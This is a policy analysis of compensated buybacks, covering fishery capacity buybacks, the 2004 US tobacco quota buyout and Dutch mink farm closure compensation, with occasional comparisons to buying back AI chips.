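*Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?* (Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico, 2026) follows 70 trawlers that fished for groundfish every year from 1994 to 2010. It tests whether their revenue rose more after 2003 in the ports that had lost more capacity. Some ports lost many more boats than others. The retired boats had brought in 61 percent of groundfish revenue in Eureka, California, and 15 percent in San Francisco. Comparing ports removes the effect of changes along the whole coast, such as new catch limits.

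The revenue of a port's remaining trawlers rose by about 1.4 percent for each percentage point of capacity the port lost. For the average trawler, whose port had lost 28 percent, this meant 47 percent more revenue a year. These boats landed more fish per trip but did not make noticeably more trips. The study found no clear gain for boats that used other gear, or for the whole trawl fleet when boats that fished only in some years were included.

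The 70 trawlers earned an estimated $67.7 million more between 2004 and 2010 than they would have without the buyback. Fuel, crew and other running costs would have taken about 55 percent of that, and loan fees another $6.5 million, which leaves $23.9 million. Strabo and colleagues also report the gain before subtracting fees, as $4.66 for every dollar of fees. That ratio overstates the programme's benefit, because the fleet paid no fees for the first two years and then barely reduced the debt. The gain was $1.52 per dollar when measured against the steady payments that would clear the loan in 30 years. It would have been $1.19 if the industry had financed the entire $46 million.

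Revenues in the ports that lost the most boats were already falling relative to the others before 2003, which weakens the evidence. The study argues that it therefore understates the gain, which is right if the decline would have continued. If those ports would have recovered anyway, the estimate is too high. Data on Dungeness crab support the main result. Many of the retired boats had also caught crab, which they landed in a different mix of ports, and the remaining crab boats also did better where more of their competitors had left.

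The gains were uneven. Trawlers in ports that had lost more than 40 percent of their capacity gained an average of almost $600,000 each over the seven years. Those in ports that had lost less than 10 percent ended up about $10,000 worse off, because they paid the same fee but benefited little.

Holland and colleagues found a similar mismatch between species. The retired boats had caught only about 6 percent of the Pacific whiting, so the whiting fleet received extra quota worth around $0.6 million a year between 2011 and 2014, while paying nearly $1.9 million a year in fees. Other groundfish boats paid $1.4 million a year and received quota worth $3.5 million. Newcomers who bought in after the allocation paid the fee but had received none of the retired boats' quota. Holland and colleagues suggest charging quota owners in future, since they are the ones who benefit.

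Their overall verdict on the buyback is favourable but less certain than the newer study's. After deducting only running costs, the extra quota was worth more than the loan cost. After also deducting fixed costs such as maintenance and equipment, it covered the payments on the original loan but not the higher payments due once unpaid interest was added.

### Bering Sea crab and pollock

In 2005 the government used a reverse auction to shrink the crab fleet in the Bering Sea, off Alaska. It bought 25 boats and 62 licences and permits for $97 million, or about $3.9 million a boat, nearly eight times the Pacific average. The industry borrowed the whole amount and agreed to repay it over 30 years through a fee on landings. Individual quotas followed here too. The industry was still repaying the loan in September 2025, when the government cut the fee for Bristol Bay red king crab to 1 percent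 but kept it at 5 percent for the other crab fisheries, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Slash Crab Fisher Fees to Pay Off Boat-Busting Loan* (2025).

An earlier buyout in the same waters did not use an auction. A 1998 law authorised the purchase of nine factory trawlers, large ships that process pollock on board, for $90 million. The remaining owners formed a cooperative and divided a fixed share of the catch among themselves. They could then fish at their own pace, and according to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* they made higher profits over longer seasons.

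### Idle licences and returning capacity

Many buybacks have achieved much less. *Commercial Fisheries* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the pollock buyout and programmes for New England groundfish and Washington State salmon. It found that the three had initially removed between 10 and 24 percent of fishing capacity. The fisheries agency had assessed only the New England programme, and only because it was required to.

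In New England, the government spent $24.4 million on 79 boats that had caught 19 percent of the groundfish. But the region also had latent licences, which were valid but unused. After the buyback, 62 previously inactive boats started fishing and replaced up to two-thirds of the capacity the government had bought. In the worst case, the programme removed only about 6 percent of the catch. At least nine of the sellers switched to lobster, which was also overfished in much of the area. Several others used the money to buy new boats and return to the fishery.

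A government could buy the latent licences first. They are usually cheap, because their holders give up little income by selling, but buying them does not reduce the current catch. If the government instead ranks bids by price per dollar of past catch, it will hardly ever buy a latent licence, because that ratio is very high when the past catch is small. In the example above, the better ranking rule leaves Boat B with its licence, and B's owner can fish much more once A and C have gone.

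Waiting can be expensive too. A 2007 buyout in another Bering Sea fishery cost $36 million for 12 licences and permits and three boats. In 2013 the same fishery borrowed another $2.7 million to buy out one unused permit.

Freezing unused licences costs the government less than buying them. Virginia suspended crab licences that nobody had used between 2004 and 2007, and said it would release them only when the crab population had stayed above a set level for three years. It also spent its entire $6.7 million budget buying 359 licences at auction. However, the rules allowed anyone who had sold a licence to buy one from another fisherman and keep fishing.

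Even among active boats, the ones that owners most want to sell tend to be the least useful to buy. Economists call this adverse selection. The seller knows more than the buyer about the quality of the goods, so a price based on the average attracts the worst. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that in several programmes the boats sold were older, in worse repair and less productive than the rest. Many of their owners were close to retirement, so the government was partly paying for departures that would soon have happened anyway. Ranking by catch helps the government avoid unproductive boats, but it cannot identify owners who were about to retire.

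Owners who stay in the fishery can also add capacity to their boats. When a buyback raises their profits, they have more money for engines and electronics, and more reason to buy them if the race to fish continues. Rules that limit one dimension of a boat, such as its length, encourage owners to expand another. Sometimes owners fund the upgrades with the buyback payments themselves. In Australia's South East Trawl Fishery, owners who sold latent licences evidently invested the proceeds in their active boats.

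Individual quotas seem to be the best protection, because an owner with a fixed share gains little from a faster boat. The South East Trawl Fishery already had them, and its efficiency gains lasted despite the reinvestment. On the Pacific coast, the gains lasted until at least 2010, although quotas had not yet begun. Strabo and colleagues think this was probably because the 2003 cut-off had removed the incentive to build up a catch record.

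### Owners who would sell but do not bid

An auction saves money only if the people who value their licences least take part. In 2009 Maryland tried to buy back small commercial crab licences, which allowed up to 50 pots each. It had $3 million to buy 2,000 licences, or an average of $1,500 each. All 3,676 holders could name their own price, but only 13 percent bid. One person asked for $425 million, and the median bid was $4,950.

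Maryland rejected every bid in the auction and offered a flat $2,260 to any licence holder who would accept it. The 683 holders who accepted outnumbered those who had bid, and 54 percent of them had never submitted a bid, even though they could have asked for $2,260 or more in the auction.

The auction and the flat offer are not fully comparable, because between the two Maryland restricted the use and sale of latent licences, which gave their holders a new reason to accept. But the restrictions did not apply to active crabbers, and only about 41 percent of the active crabbers who accepted the offer had bid in the auction.

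DePiper surveyed licence holders in both states to find out why people had not bid. Those who fished little and would have accepted a low price were especially unlikely to bid. Working out a price takes effort, and someone with a barely used licence has little to gain from it. A fixed-price offer requires only a yes or no. Large owners of AI chips, by contrast, employ staff to price assets.

Some licences also had value that did not appear in catch records. Crabbers who wanted to pass their licence on to their family, or who enjoyed crabbing, asked for 30 to 40 percent more than otherwise similar bidders. An extra $6,500 to $20,000 in yearly profit would have raised their bids by about the same amount. A government that bases its offers on past profits will therefore offer these people too little.

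DePiper estimates that low participation left the two states with only 47 to 64 percent of the licences they could have bought with the same money. The shortfall is large, although the benchmark is an ideal that assumes everyone takes part and relies partly on what people told a survey they would accept. The Maryland auction did help the state choose its flat price, which about a quarter of the bids fell below.

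### Investing in the hope of a buyback

A buyback can also enlarge the fleet before it begins, if investors expect it. Suppose a boat costs $1 million and is equally likely to earn its owner $1.8 million if fishing goes well or $100,000 in scrap if it goes badly. The average return is $950,000, so a careful investor does not buy the boat. If the investor expects the government to pay $500,000 for the boat in bad times, the average return rises to $1.15 million, and buying it makes sense. If many investors reason this way, they create the surplus of boats that the government later pays to remove.

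In a 2007 article, Clark, Munro, Sumaila and Sutinen developed this argument as a problem of time consistency, meaning that a policy which looks best in advance stops looking best when the time comes to carry it out. Before anyone invests, the government would like to promise that there will be no future buybacks. But once the fleet is too large and its owners are in trouble, paying them may again be the easiest solution, so investors have little reason to believe the promise. According to Holland and colleagues, Clark and colleagues also argued that planned quotas do not solve the problem by themselves, because owners may still overinvest before the quotas begin.

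The argument is mainly theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured how many boats owners have bought for this reason. But governments have given owners reason to hope for more buybacks. British Columbia ran five buybacks of salmon boats or licences, and Texas held 12 rounds for its shrimp licences. In Taiwan the first offers were apparently too low to attract enough sellers, so the government raised them in later rounds, which rewards owners who hold out.

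Repeated rounds also have advantages, because owners learn what a realistic bid looks like and officials can correct a bad ranking rule. People involved in British Columbia's 1998–2000 programme believed that several rounds had allowed it to retire more boats at a lower cost. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* suggests announcing in advance that payments will fall the longer an owner waits.

Who pays also affects what owners expect. Squires, Joseph and Groves (2006), in *Buybacks in Fisheries*, point out that an industry that finances its own buyback bears the cost of any overinvestment that the prospect of a buyback encourages. Norwegian boat owners reportedly planned to fund a buyback themselves, but dropped the plan when they learned that the government was willing to pay. The Pacific groundfish loan put most of the cost on the industry, although fishermen may have learned from the $5.9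 million reduction in 2020 that such debts are negotiable.

### When only one country buys

When fish cross borders, a buyback in one country can benefit fleets from others. Italy paid its fishermen to stop catching Mediterranean swordfish with drift nets, which hang in the open sea like curtains. Boat owners and crew could take a retirement allowance if they gave up fishing, or a conversion allowance if they moved to other gear or work. With fewer Italian competitors, foreign fleets fishing for the same swordfish expanded.

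A programme for Pacific tuna involved more of the countries responsible and retired Japanese and Taiwanese longliners, which catch tuna on lines with many hooks. Squires and colleagues consider it more successful than the Italian one, though they give no vessel numbers for either. Owners outside the programme offset part of the reduction by adding boats, especially ones under 24 metres long.

The tuna programme had a possible way to restrain outsiders, which Italy lacked. Japan is the main market for sashimi-quality tuna, so a longliner that could not sell there would struggle to make a profit. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* concludes that an international buyback must leave each country better off inside the agreement than outside it and keep newcomers out. If only one country bought up its AI chips, developers elsewhere could likewise expand, unless the few companies able to make advanced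 chips refused to supply them.

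## Flat payments for cancelled tobacco quotas

Owners could refuse the offer in most fishing buybacks, but when the United States bought out its tobacco quotas in 2004, Congress cancelled all of them at once and offered every owner the same price per pound. Officials had nothing to collect and no bids to rank, so they mainly had to decide whom to pay, how much, and with whose money.

### How a limit on sales became an asset

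A tobacco quota set how many pounds a farm could sell each year. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated how much leaf buyers would take at or above a guaranteed minimum price, and divided that amount among farms that already held quota. If nobody at auction would pay more than the minimum, a growers' cooperative bought the leaf with a federal loan, stored it, and repaid the loan when it found a buyer (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, *The Post-Buyout Experience*, 2009).

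The guaranteed price was higher than the cost of growing tobacco, so farmers wanted to sell more than their quotas allowed and rented quota from other owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* gives average rents for 2003 of $0.57 a pound for burley and $0.63 for flue-cured, the two main types of American tobacco. These rents were about a third of the guaranteed price.

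Owners could also sell their quotas. The average price in Kentucky was $1.75 a pound in 1999, when a year's rent was $0.40, and $2.58 in 2001, when rent was $0.62. At 5 percent interest, a rent of $0.40 a year would be worth $8 if it continued forever, but the 1999 price equalled the value of only about five years' rent. Buyers paid less than a quarter of the $8 because they expected the government to keep cutting quotas or to abolish them.

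Many quota owners no longer farmed. Only active growers could buy quota, but they could keep it after retiring and leave it to their heirs. By the early 2000s about 57,000 farms grew tobacco, while some 359,000 other people owned quota and rented it out. In the mid-1990s growers owned about 44 percent of the burley quota they used and 33 percent of the flue-cured quota.

The system was failing by then. The guaranteed price kept American leaf more expensive than foreign leaf, so manufacturers bought more from abroad. As demand fell, USDA cut quotas, and the national total for the two main types fell by 54 percent between 1997 and 2004. Growers who had barns and machinery to pay for then bid more for the remaining quota.

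The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center's *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (2004) describes the effect on a typical burley grower in Tennessee. In 1997 the grower sold 10,000 pounds, paid 8 to 10 cents a pound for quota and made $8,000 to $9,000. By 2004 the same farm could sell only 4,200 pounds, quota cost about 60 cents a pound, and the year's profit was $1,000 at best.

Congress had provided $860 million in emergency aid and spent about $625 million taking over unsold leaf from 1999, which officials eventually buried in landfills. Cigarette makers had also agreed in 1999 to pay growers and quota owners $5.15 billion over 12 years. According to the Congressional Research Service, growers could afford the rising rents mainly because of this help, so part of the aid meant for growers went to their landlords.

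### The terms of the 2004 Act

The *Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004* ended tobacco quotas and price support after that year's crop. From 2005, anyone could grow any amount of tobacco anywhere in the country, so the government was buying out a privilege rather than a product. Australia's gun buyback aimed to reduce the number of guns in private hands, whereas the tobacco buyout removed a limit on production, and USDA expected output to grow in the long run.

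Quota owners could claim $7 for each pound of their farm's basic quota for 2002. Growers could claim up to $3 for each pound of effective quota, which was the basic quota adjusted for leases and for unsold or oversold pounds from the year before. They earned $1 per pound for each year from 2002 to 2004 in which they had shared the risk of producing a crop. The government would pay both groups in ten equal yearly instalments.

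A farmer who grew tobacco on their own quota received both payments. The average North Carolina tobacco farm produced about 45,000 pounds in 2002. An operator who owned 33 percent of that farm's quota would receive about $104,000 as an owner and $135,000 as a grower over the ten years. The landlords who owned the rest would share about $211,000.

The Act gave the owners' payments to whoever owned the farm on 22 October 2004, when the president signed the law, but based the amount on the pounds of quota the farm had in 2002. Someone who bought a farm in 2003 could therefore claim for a quota that somebody else had owned in 2002.

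Congress probably chose 2002 because it was the last full season before members introduced the rival bills in 2003. By then, owners could no longer enlarge their 2002 quotas to claim more. Using 2002 also protected owners from the cuts of the next two years, which reduced the national quota for the main types by another 15 percent. An offer of $7 per pound of 2002 quota was worth about $8.20 for each pound that remained in 2004. USDA made a similar adjustment for growers. For example, it treated a flue-cured farm whose quota had fallen from 1,000 pounds to 810 as if it had grown 1,000 pounds every year.

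The Act required the Secretary of Agriculture to "offer" each quota owner a contract, but owners who refused still lost their quotas. They could not hold out for a higher price because the government had created the quotas and could cancel them without the owners' cooperation. AI chips are physical goods, which the government could not cancel in this way.

The contracts turned a ten-year political promise into a debt that owners could enforce or sell. Congress also described the payments in the Act as "full and fair consideration" for the loss of the quotas, presumably to discourage claims for more.

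Owners and growers could enrol between 14 March and 17 June 2005, under rules that USDA (2005) published that spring. Latecomers could still join but lost any instalments they had missed. The county offices that had run the quota system already held most of the records. If two people claimed the same quota, USDA paid neither until they agreed or exhausted their appeals.

Estimates of the number of eligible owners ranged from about 416,000, in Womach's *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (2005), to 437,000, in Capehart's *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* (2005). Both date from before enrolment ended, so they do not show how many people signed, though eligible owners had little reason not to.

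### What $7 over ten years was worth

Money that arrives later is worth less because its owner could have earned interest on it. At 5 percent interest, a payment of $0.70 due in one year is worth $0.67 today, and one due in ten years is worth $0.43. If the first payment comes after one year, all ten are worth $5.41 at 5 percent and $4.70 at 8 percent. On the same assumptions, a grower's $3 was worth $2.32 or $2.01. The actual schedule was slightly better for recipients, since USDA planned to make the first payment in mid-2005 and the second in January 2006.

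Owners and growers who wanted their money sooner could transfer the payments to a bank in exchange for a lump sum. To protect them from bad offers, USDA required the bank to pay at least the present value of the instalments, discounted at the prime rate (a standard rate for banks' best customers) plus two percentage points, rounded to a whole number. The prime rate was about 6 percent in mid-2005, so the discount rate was 8 percent.

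An owner with 10,000 pounds of quota, for example, was due $7,000 a year. Sellers who transferred the whole contract had to keep the 2005 instalment, which left nine payments totalling $63,000. One year before the first of these, the minimum price for all nine was about $43,700, though banks could offer more to win customers.

Paying in instalments kept the yearly cost down, but it was an expensive way to give people cash. The federal government could borrow at a lower rate than the one in USDA's formula, so if it had borrowed the money itself and paid owners immediately, it could have given those who wanted a lump sum more than the minimum price at the same cost.

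### Who paid, and why some of them sued

Owners were due about $6.7 billion and growers $2.9 billion, a total of $9.6 billion. The Act capped total spending at $10.14 billion, leaving around $500 million for losses on the leaf that cooperatives still held. Ending price support would reduce the value of that leaf, so Congress had to cover this loss as well.

The money came from a levy on every company that made or imported tobacco products for the American market. USDA first divided each year's bill among six types of product, assigning 96.3 percent to cigarettes in the first year. It then divided each type's share among companies in proportion to their current sales, using data from the tobacco tax returns they already filed.

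USDA's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2005) estimated the levy at about 4.8 cents on a $3.81 pack of cigarettes and projected that companies would pass most of it on to smokers. Since smokers do not cut back much when prices rise, the increase would reduce cigarette consumption by less than 1 percent. The levy had to raise a fixed sum, so if one company closed, the others would pay more.

Swisher International, a cigar maker, challenged the levy in court. It had bought less than 1 percent of its tobacco through the price-support system, yet it paid $11 million in the first year and expected to pay more than $100 million in all. It argued that the government was taking its property without compensation, charging it for a programme it had hardly taken part in, and dividing the bill unfairly.

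A federal appeals court rejected all three arguments. In *Swisher International, Inc. v. Schafer*, Anderson (2008) held for the court that the constitutional rule on taking property does not apply to a mere obligation to pay money. The court also distinguished the levy from a charge for retired coal miners' health care that the Supreme Court had blocked in 1998. The company in that case had left the coal business decades earlier, while Swisher owed money only because it still sold tobacco. Congress could reasonably charge companies that stood to gain from cheaper leaf and could pass the cost on to customers.

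Swisher appealed to the Supreme Court, which did not take the case. Kagan, West and colleagues opposed the appeal in a brief, *Swisher Int'l, Inc. v. Vilsack* (2009), that called the levy "in effect, a tax with a sunset provision". Tobacco Law Blog's *New York Federal Court Upholds Government's Imposition of Tobacco Buy-Out Assessments* (2011) reports that another court rejected similar claims from Native Wholesale Supply, an importer that also argued the Act did not apply to companies owned by Native Americans.

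Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, objected to how USDA divided the cost among products. The formula combined sales volumes with tax rates, and USDA was still using 2003 rates. Current rates would presumably have shifted some of the cost from cigarettes to other products. According to the South Carolina Law Review's *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Vilsack, No. 12-2498* (2013), an appeals court found the Act unclear on this point and USDA's reading permissible. These cases make a levy on current sales look legally safer than a charge for past conduct.

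### Bargaining over the price

Earlier proposals for a buyout had failed, including one in a national tobacco settlement that collapsed in 1998. Few quota owners and growers supported a buyout then, but more did as quotas shrank. They still disagreed about what should replace the system. Growers who rented most of their quota wanted to stop paying rent. Farmers without quota wanted to be allowed to grow tobacco. Some health advocates preferred to keep the quotas because they limited production.

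In May 2001 a presidential commission of farm, health and rural development advocates recommended a buyout funded by a cigarette tax of about 17 cents a pack for five years. The commission wanted to keep price support and give active growers licences that they could not sell or rent out. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that growers who received such a licence would be compensated without having lost anything.

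Philip Morris also supported a buyout and offered to help pay for it, provided that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to regulate tobacco. The buyout appealed to the company partly because it would make leaf cheaper. A saving of $0.60 a pound on the 450 million pounds manufacturers planned to buy in 2004 would total $270 million a year. No other major manufacturer was known to support either a buyout or FDA regulation.

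Most of the bills offered owners $8 a pound and growers $4. The House and Senate eventually attached different versions to a corporate tax bill, and a joint committee combined them in October 2004:

| | House version | Senate version | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, per pound | $7 | $8 | $7 |
| Growers, per pound | $3 | $4 | $3 |
| Yearly instalments | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Present value of the owners' payment at 5 percent | $6.06 | $6.18 | $5.41 |
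| Estimated cost | $9.6 billion | $12 billion | up to $10.14 billion |
| Who pays | Federal treasury | Tobacco companies | Tobacco companies |
| FDA regulation | No | Yes | No |

The House's $7 would have been worth almost as much to owners as the Senate's $8, because they would have received it in half the time. The final Act combined the lower price with the slower schedule. It also cost farmers the remaining $2.6 billion or so from the 1999 agreement, since cigarette makers could deduct the cost of an industry-funded buyout from what they owed. Growers in Pennsylvania and Maryland had received payments under that agreement but had never joined the quota system, so they lost those payments and got nothing from the buyout.

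Compensation thus won over the people who were losing their quotas, but many of the companies that funded it had not agreed to pay. Philip Morris got the buyout without the regulation it had asked for. Its competitors also had to pay the levy, although the deduction reduced cigarette makers' net cost to perhaps $7.5 billion.

### What happened to the farms

Tobacco farming consolidated very quickly. Dohlman and colleagues report that the number of farms fell by more than half in the year after the buyout. The agricultural census, which takes place every five years, shows the longer trend, in figures from the University of Kentucky's *2022 Tobacco Census Data for Kentucky*:

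| Year | US tobacco farms |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 56,977 |
| 2007 | 16,234 |
| 2012 | 10,014 |
| 2017 | 6,237 |
| 2022 | 2,987 |

The number of tobacco farms fell by almost 6 percent a year between 1982 and 2002, then by 22 percent a year over the next five years, so the buyout probably caused much of the later drop. The decline since 2007 is harder to attribute to the buyout because demand for American leaf was also weak. In Pennsylvania, which was outside the old quota system, the number of tobacco farms rose from 897 in 2002 to 1,312 in 2012 before it also collapsed.

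The farms that remained grew much larger. Between 2004 and 2007, the average acreage per grower rose from 5 to 10.5 for burley and from 32 to 84 for flue-cured tobacco. Foreman and McBride found in *Policy Reform in the Tobacco Industry* (2011) that flue-cured growers were also more likely to invest in their tobacco operations.

Leaf prices fell by about 20 percent soon after the buyout. Output dropped sharply at first. Exports later improved, but in 2009 the total area planted was still below its pre-buyout level. Growers had also lost their guaranteed price, so more of them signed contracts to sell to manufacturers in advance. The share of burley growers with such contracts rose from 31 percent in 2004 to 71 percent in 2006.

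### Windfall or the price of reform

North Carolina and Kentucky were due to receive two-thirds of the money. The average owner's payments came to about $16,000 over ten years. Growers averaged about $51,000, on top of anything they received as owners. If growers still owned the same share of quota as in the mid-1990s, people who did not grow tobacco received roughly $4.2 billion, or 44 percent of the total.

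The buyout paid these landlords $0.70 a pound each year for ten years, more than the roughly $0.60 they had been collecting in yearly rent, and it paid on more pounds than they still had in 2004. Even discounted at 5 percent a year, the payments were worth about twice the $2.58 a pound at which quota had sold in Kentucky in 2001. USDA defended the rate of $7 a pound as within the range of several agricultural colleges' estimates of what quota was worth, and noted that the market price had fallen because people expected quotas to be cut or abolished.

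Whether owners deserved the higher figure depends on how long they were entitled to expect the quota system to last. If it would have lasted indefinitely, even $8 a pound might have been fair. But buyers in Kentucky were evidently unwilling to count on more than about five years, and owners had no obvious claim to be paid as if there were no risk of the system ending.

The flat $3 a pound for growers did not match their losses well. A 20 percent fall from a price of about $2.00 cost them $0.40 a pound. Growers who had rented all their quota no longer paid about $0.60 a pound in rent, so they gained even before compensation. Growers who owned all their quota saved no rent. They received $10 a pound, with a present value of $7.72 at 5 percent interest. Their loss of $0.40 a pound each year would have a present value of $8 if it lasted forever. A formula based on each farm's losses would have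 been fairer, but USDA would have had to examine the accounts of tens of thousands of farms.

The best defence of the payments is that they ended a system that Congress had repeatedly rescued. Without a buyout, lawmakers might have kept providing emergency aid for years while growers paid ever higher rents. Quota owners were numerous and concentrated in a few states, so abolition without compensation would have been hard to pass. These reasons justify paying owners something, but not necessarily $7. Most earlier bills had offered $8, and disputes over FDA regulation and funding had delayed the legislation more than the price had. Owners and growers then welcomed a less generous Act, so they might have accepted an even lower price.

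## An early closing date for Dutch mink farms

American quota owners lost their quotas at once and then received payments for ten years. The Netherlands at first gave its mink farmers a long time to close and very little money. A law that took effect in January 2013 banned fur farming on ethical grounds but let existing farms continue until the end of 2023. When coronavirus outbreaks led the government to close the farms three years early, it had to put a value on the lost years.

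### Eleven years' notice

Only farmers who registered in early 2013 could use the transition period. They had to report how many breeding females they kept and how much housing they had, and they could not expand. Nobody could start a new farm. The state also offered subsidies for demolishing mink sheds or converting them to another use.

In 2014 a court set the ban aside because it gave farmers too little compensation. An appeal court reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in December 2016. *Advies omtrent nadeelcompensatie aspecten* (Van Lenthe, Luijendijk and Fourie, 2020), a report that the agriculture ministry commissioned from a firm of valuers, summarises the appeal court's reasoning. The appeal court considered the transition period a form of compensation because farmers could use it to earn back their investments. The period would have failed to compensate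 them only if the farms had made no profit at all in those years, and the court expected most of the period to be profitable.

The value of the time depended on pelt prices. A farm with 1,500 breeding females, about as many as one person can look after, produces about 8,250 pelts a year. At the 2013 price of about €68 a pelt, its revenue was around €365,000 higher than at a more usual price of €24. That extra revenue roughly equalled the cost of new sheds and equipment. Prices then collapsed. Between 2016 and 2020, such a farm earned about €48,500 a year before overheads and the owner's pay, which left almost nothing to recover an investment. The court's expectation of profits therefore looks much weaker for the later years than for the early ones.

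Few farmers used the period to leave early. In *Economisch gevolgen voortijdig stoppen pelsdierhouderij*, a calculation by Wageningen Economic Research for the ministry, Van Horne, Baltussen and Bergevoet count about 150 farms with a million breeding females in 2013, and 128 farms with 807,000 in 2019. Low pelt prices explain part of the fall, since some owners left their sheds empty until the market improved. By September 2020, only about ten sites had closed because of the demolition and conversion subsidies. An owner who may operate until a fixed date has little reason to stop earlier while the business still covers its running costs.

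### Three years cut off

In April 2020 Dutch authorities found the coronavirus on a mink farm, and by mid-May they knew that mink could pass it back to people. They killed all the animals on each infected farm, but the virus kept spreading to new farms. The government's outbreak advisers feared that the farms would become a lasting reservoir of the virus.

The cabinet had been considering a voluntary closure scheme. On 28 August 2020 it dropped that idea and announced that every mink farm would have to close after the coming pelting season. It reasoned that a voluntary scheme might leave some farms open.

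The farming calendar made early closure easier. Mink mate in March and give birth in April and May, and farmers kill most of the animals for their pelts in November and December. Closing after the pelting season let uninfected farms sell their 2020 production and left the state with few live animals to deal with. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2020), a set of the agriculture minister's answers to the lower house of parliament, authorities had culled the mink at 70 sites by 23 November. Another 44 sites had finished pelting and stood empty, and 12 had not yet finished, with about 120,000 animals.

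The new law took effect on 25 December, and farmers had until 8 January 2021 to stop. Anyone who still kept mink after that risked up to six months in detention or a fine of €21,750. Farmers already had to report how many animals they had every week because of the virus, and inspectors planned spot checks once the ban was in force. Mink farms are hard to hide because they need a permit, long rows of sheds and daily deliveries of feed, whereas Australia's police could not know who had a banned rifle at home.

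The minister told parliament that the state had to pay something. The European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between the public interest and the burden on owners, and farmers could not have foreseen that a closing date fixed in law would be brought forward by three years. But the state was restricting the use of property rather than taking it, so in the minister's view it owed only the part of the loss that went beyond an ordinary business risk. The farmers' organisations asked for full compensation. Members of one party in parliament had heard that the sector put its total loss at about €300 million.

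### Who could claim

A policy rule that the Dutch agriculture minister signed on 1 February 2021 offers mink farmers compensation, based on their losses, for the three years lost to the early closing date (Minister van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit, 2021).

Only farmers who had registered in 2013 could claim. The reference date was 28 August 2020, the day of the announcement. Farmers could not claim for a site if they had no valid permit for it on that date, or if they had already completed a subsidised conversion and promised not to restart. If a site had stood empty throughout 2020, the owner had to show that production could have resumed immediately, for example with photographs of intact sheds. Owners who had begun dismantling their sheds after the announcement could still claim if an invoice from a contractor or scrap dealer proved the timing. Without that provision, farmers would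 have had a reason to leave everything standing until the money arrived.

Feed suppliers, transport firms and other businesses that depended on the farms received nothing. The minister had not assessed the effects on them, because the original ban and its subsidies had covered only the farms.

The main payment depended on the number of breeding females a farmer could lawfully keep at each site. Officials took the lowest of three figures: the number in the latest environmental permit, the number in any nature permit, and the number the farmer had reported in 2013. A farmer who had expanded illegally therefore got nothing for the extra animals. By contrast, several Australian states had paid for machine guns that were already illegal.

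However, the rule did pay for unused lawful capacity. Van Horne and colleagues' figures suggest that the remaining farms had room for roughly 950,000 females, but farmers kept only 701,000 in 2020. If all the unused places qualified, they added between €24 million and €32 million to the bill. These places resemble the latent licences in fishing buybacks. Farmers could have filled them again if pelt prices had recovered, but some would probably have stayed empty until 2024.

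### The formula for one farm

The policy rule adds up four kinds of loss and subtracts 15 percent. For a farm with 1,500 breeding females, one full-time owner and no employees, the calculation runs as follows:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | 1,500 females × €51 × 3 years | €229,500 |
| Owner's time to find other work | 2 × €66,500 | €133,000 |
| Females that could not be exported | 1,500 × €5 | €7,500 |
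| Severance pay for staff | No employees | €0 |
| Total loss | | €370,000 |
| Normal business risk | 15 percent of the total | −€55,500 |
| Payment | | €314,500 |

The rule calculates lost income by assuming that each female yields 5.5 pelts a year and that each pelt sells for €24. On those figures, the farm loses €198,000 in yearly revenue. It also saves €121,980 a year, because it no longer buys feed, treats animals or disposes of manure, and because the owner's labour becomes available for other work. The net loss is €76,020 a year, or about €51 for each female. The ban removed three production years, so the rule multiplies the yearly loss by three.

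The first calculation treats the owner as free to earn a wage elsewhere from the first day, which is unrealistic for someone who has weeks to change career and cannot claim unemployment benefit. The rule therefore adds a full year's standard income of €66,500 for the first year and half that amount for each of the next two. Each owner counts as at most one full-time worker, however long their hours. Van Lenthe and colleagues had suggested this payment only for family farms because they assumed that owners of large farms had other businesses. The minister extended it to every owner who worked on the farm.

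This part of the formula is generous to an owner who quickly finds another job. Over three years, the formula deducts about €90,000 for the owner's labour at a farm worker's wage, then adds back €133,000 for the same labour at a farm manager's income. Before the 15 percent discount, such an owner is about €43,000 better off than if the formula had ignored their labour.

Farmers who closed would normally have sold their best breeding females to breeders abroad. A national ban on transporting mink prevented this, so they had to kill the animals for their pelts. Van Lenthe and colleagues estimated that, with so much Dutch breeding stock suddenly on the market, a female would have sold for about €25, about €5 more than her pelt.

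Dutch employers generally owe severance pay to workers they dismiss. Mink farmers would have owed some of it in 2024 anyway, but by then many workers would have found other jobs. The rule refunds farmers 60 percent of the severance they pay. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), the minister put the severance for a 55-year-old with 15 years' service and a monthly wage of €2,500 at about €25,000. The formula quoted in the same answer, a third of a month's pay for each year of service, gives half that. The refund excludes anyone hired after 28 August 2020, because the farmer hired them knowing the risk.

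The final 15 percent is for business risk, the share of the loss that the government expected any livestock farmer to bear. Van Lenthe and colleagues recommended 10 to 20 percent after reviewing earlier cases. Dutch courts had accepted a 20 percent discount for a shipyard after a drawbridge stopped opening, and 30 percent for a ferry operator after the river level changed. They had once left cockle fishers to bear their entire loss, because the fishers depended on yearly permits and the authorities had been tightening protection of the area for decades. The mink farmers could expect animal disease, but they had a closing date set by law, and mink had seldom been ill before.

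The minister chose a percentage discount over a threshold, under which farmers would have received only the part of their loss above a set amount. A threshold can leave some claimants with nothing. It also usually depends on a firm's turnover, so officials would have had to examine each farm's accounts.

Farmers could also claim reasonable fees for professional help, and interest from the day their application was complete. They could apply from 1 March 2021 and received 20 percent of the claim as an advance, although the minister had told parliament in November 2020 that an advance was unnecessary because payment would come quickly.

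The formula did not cover demolition. The government had reserved €32 million for demolition and conversion, but the European rules that had allowed the demolition subsidy required farmers to give up production voluntarily in return for the money. The early ban made closure compulsory, so the government had to draft a new subsidy under different rules and submit it to the European Commission.

### What a lost year was worth

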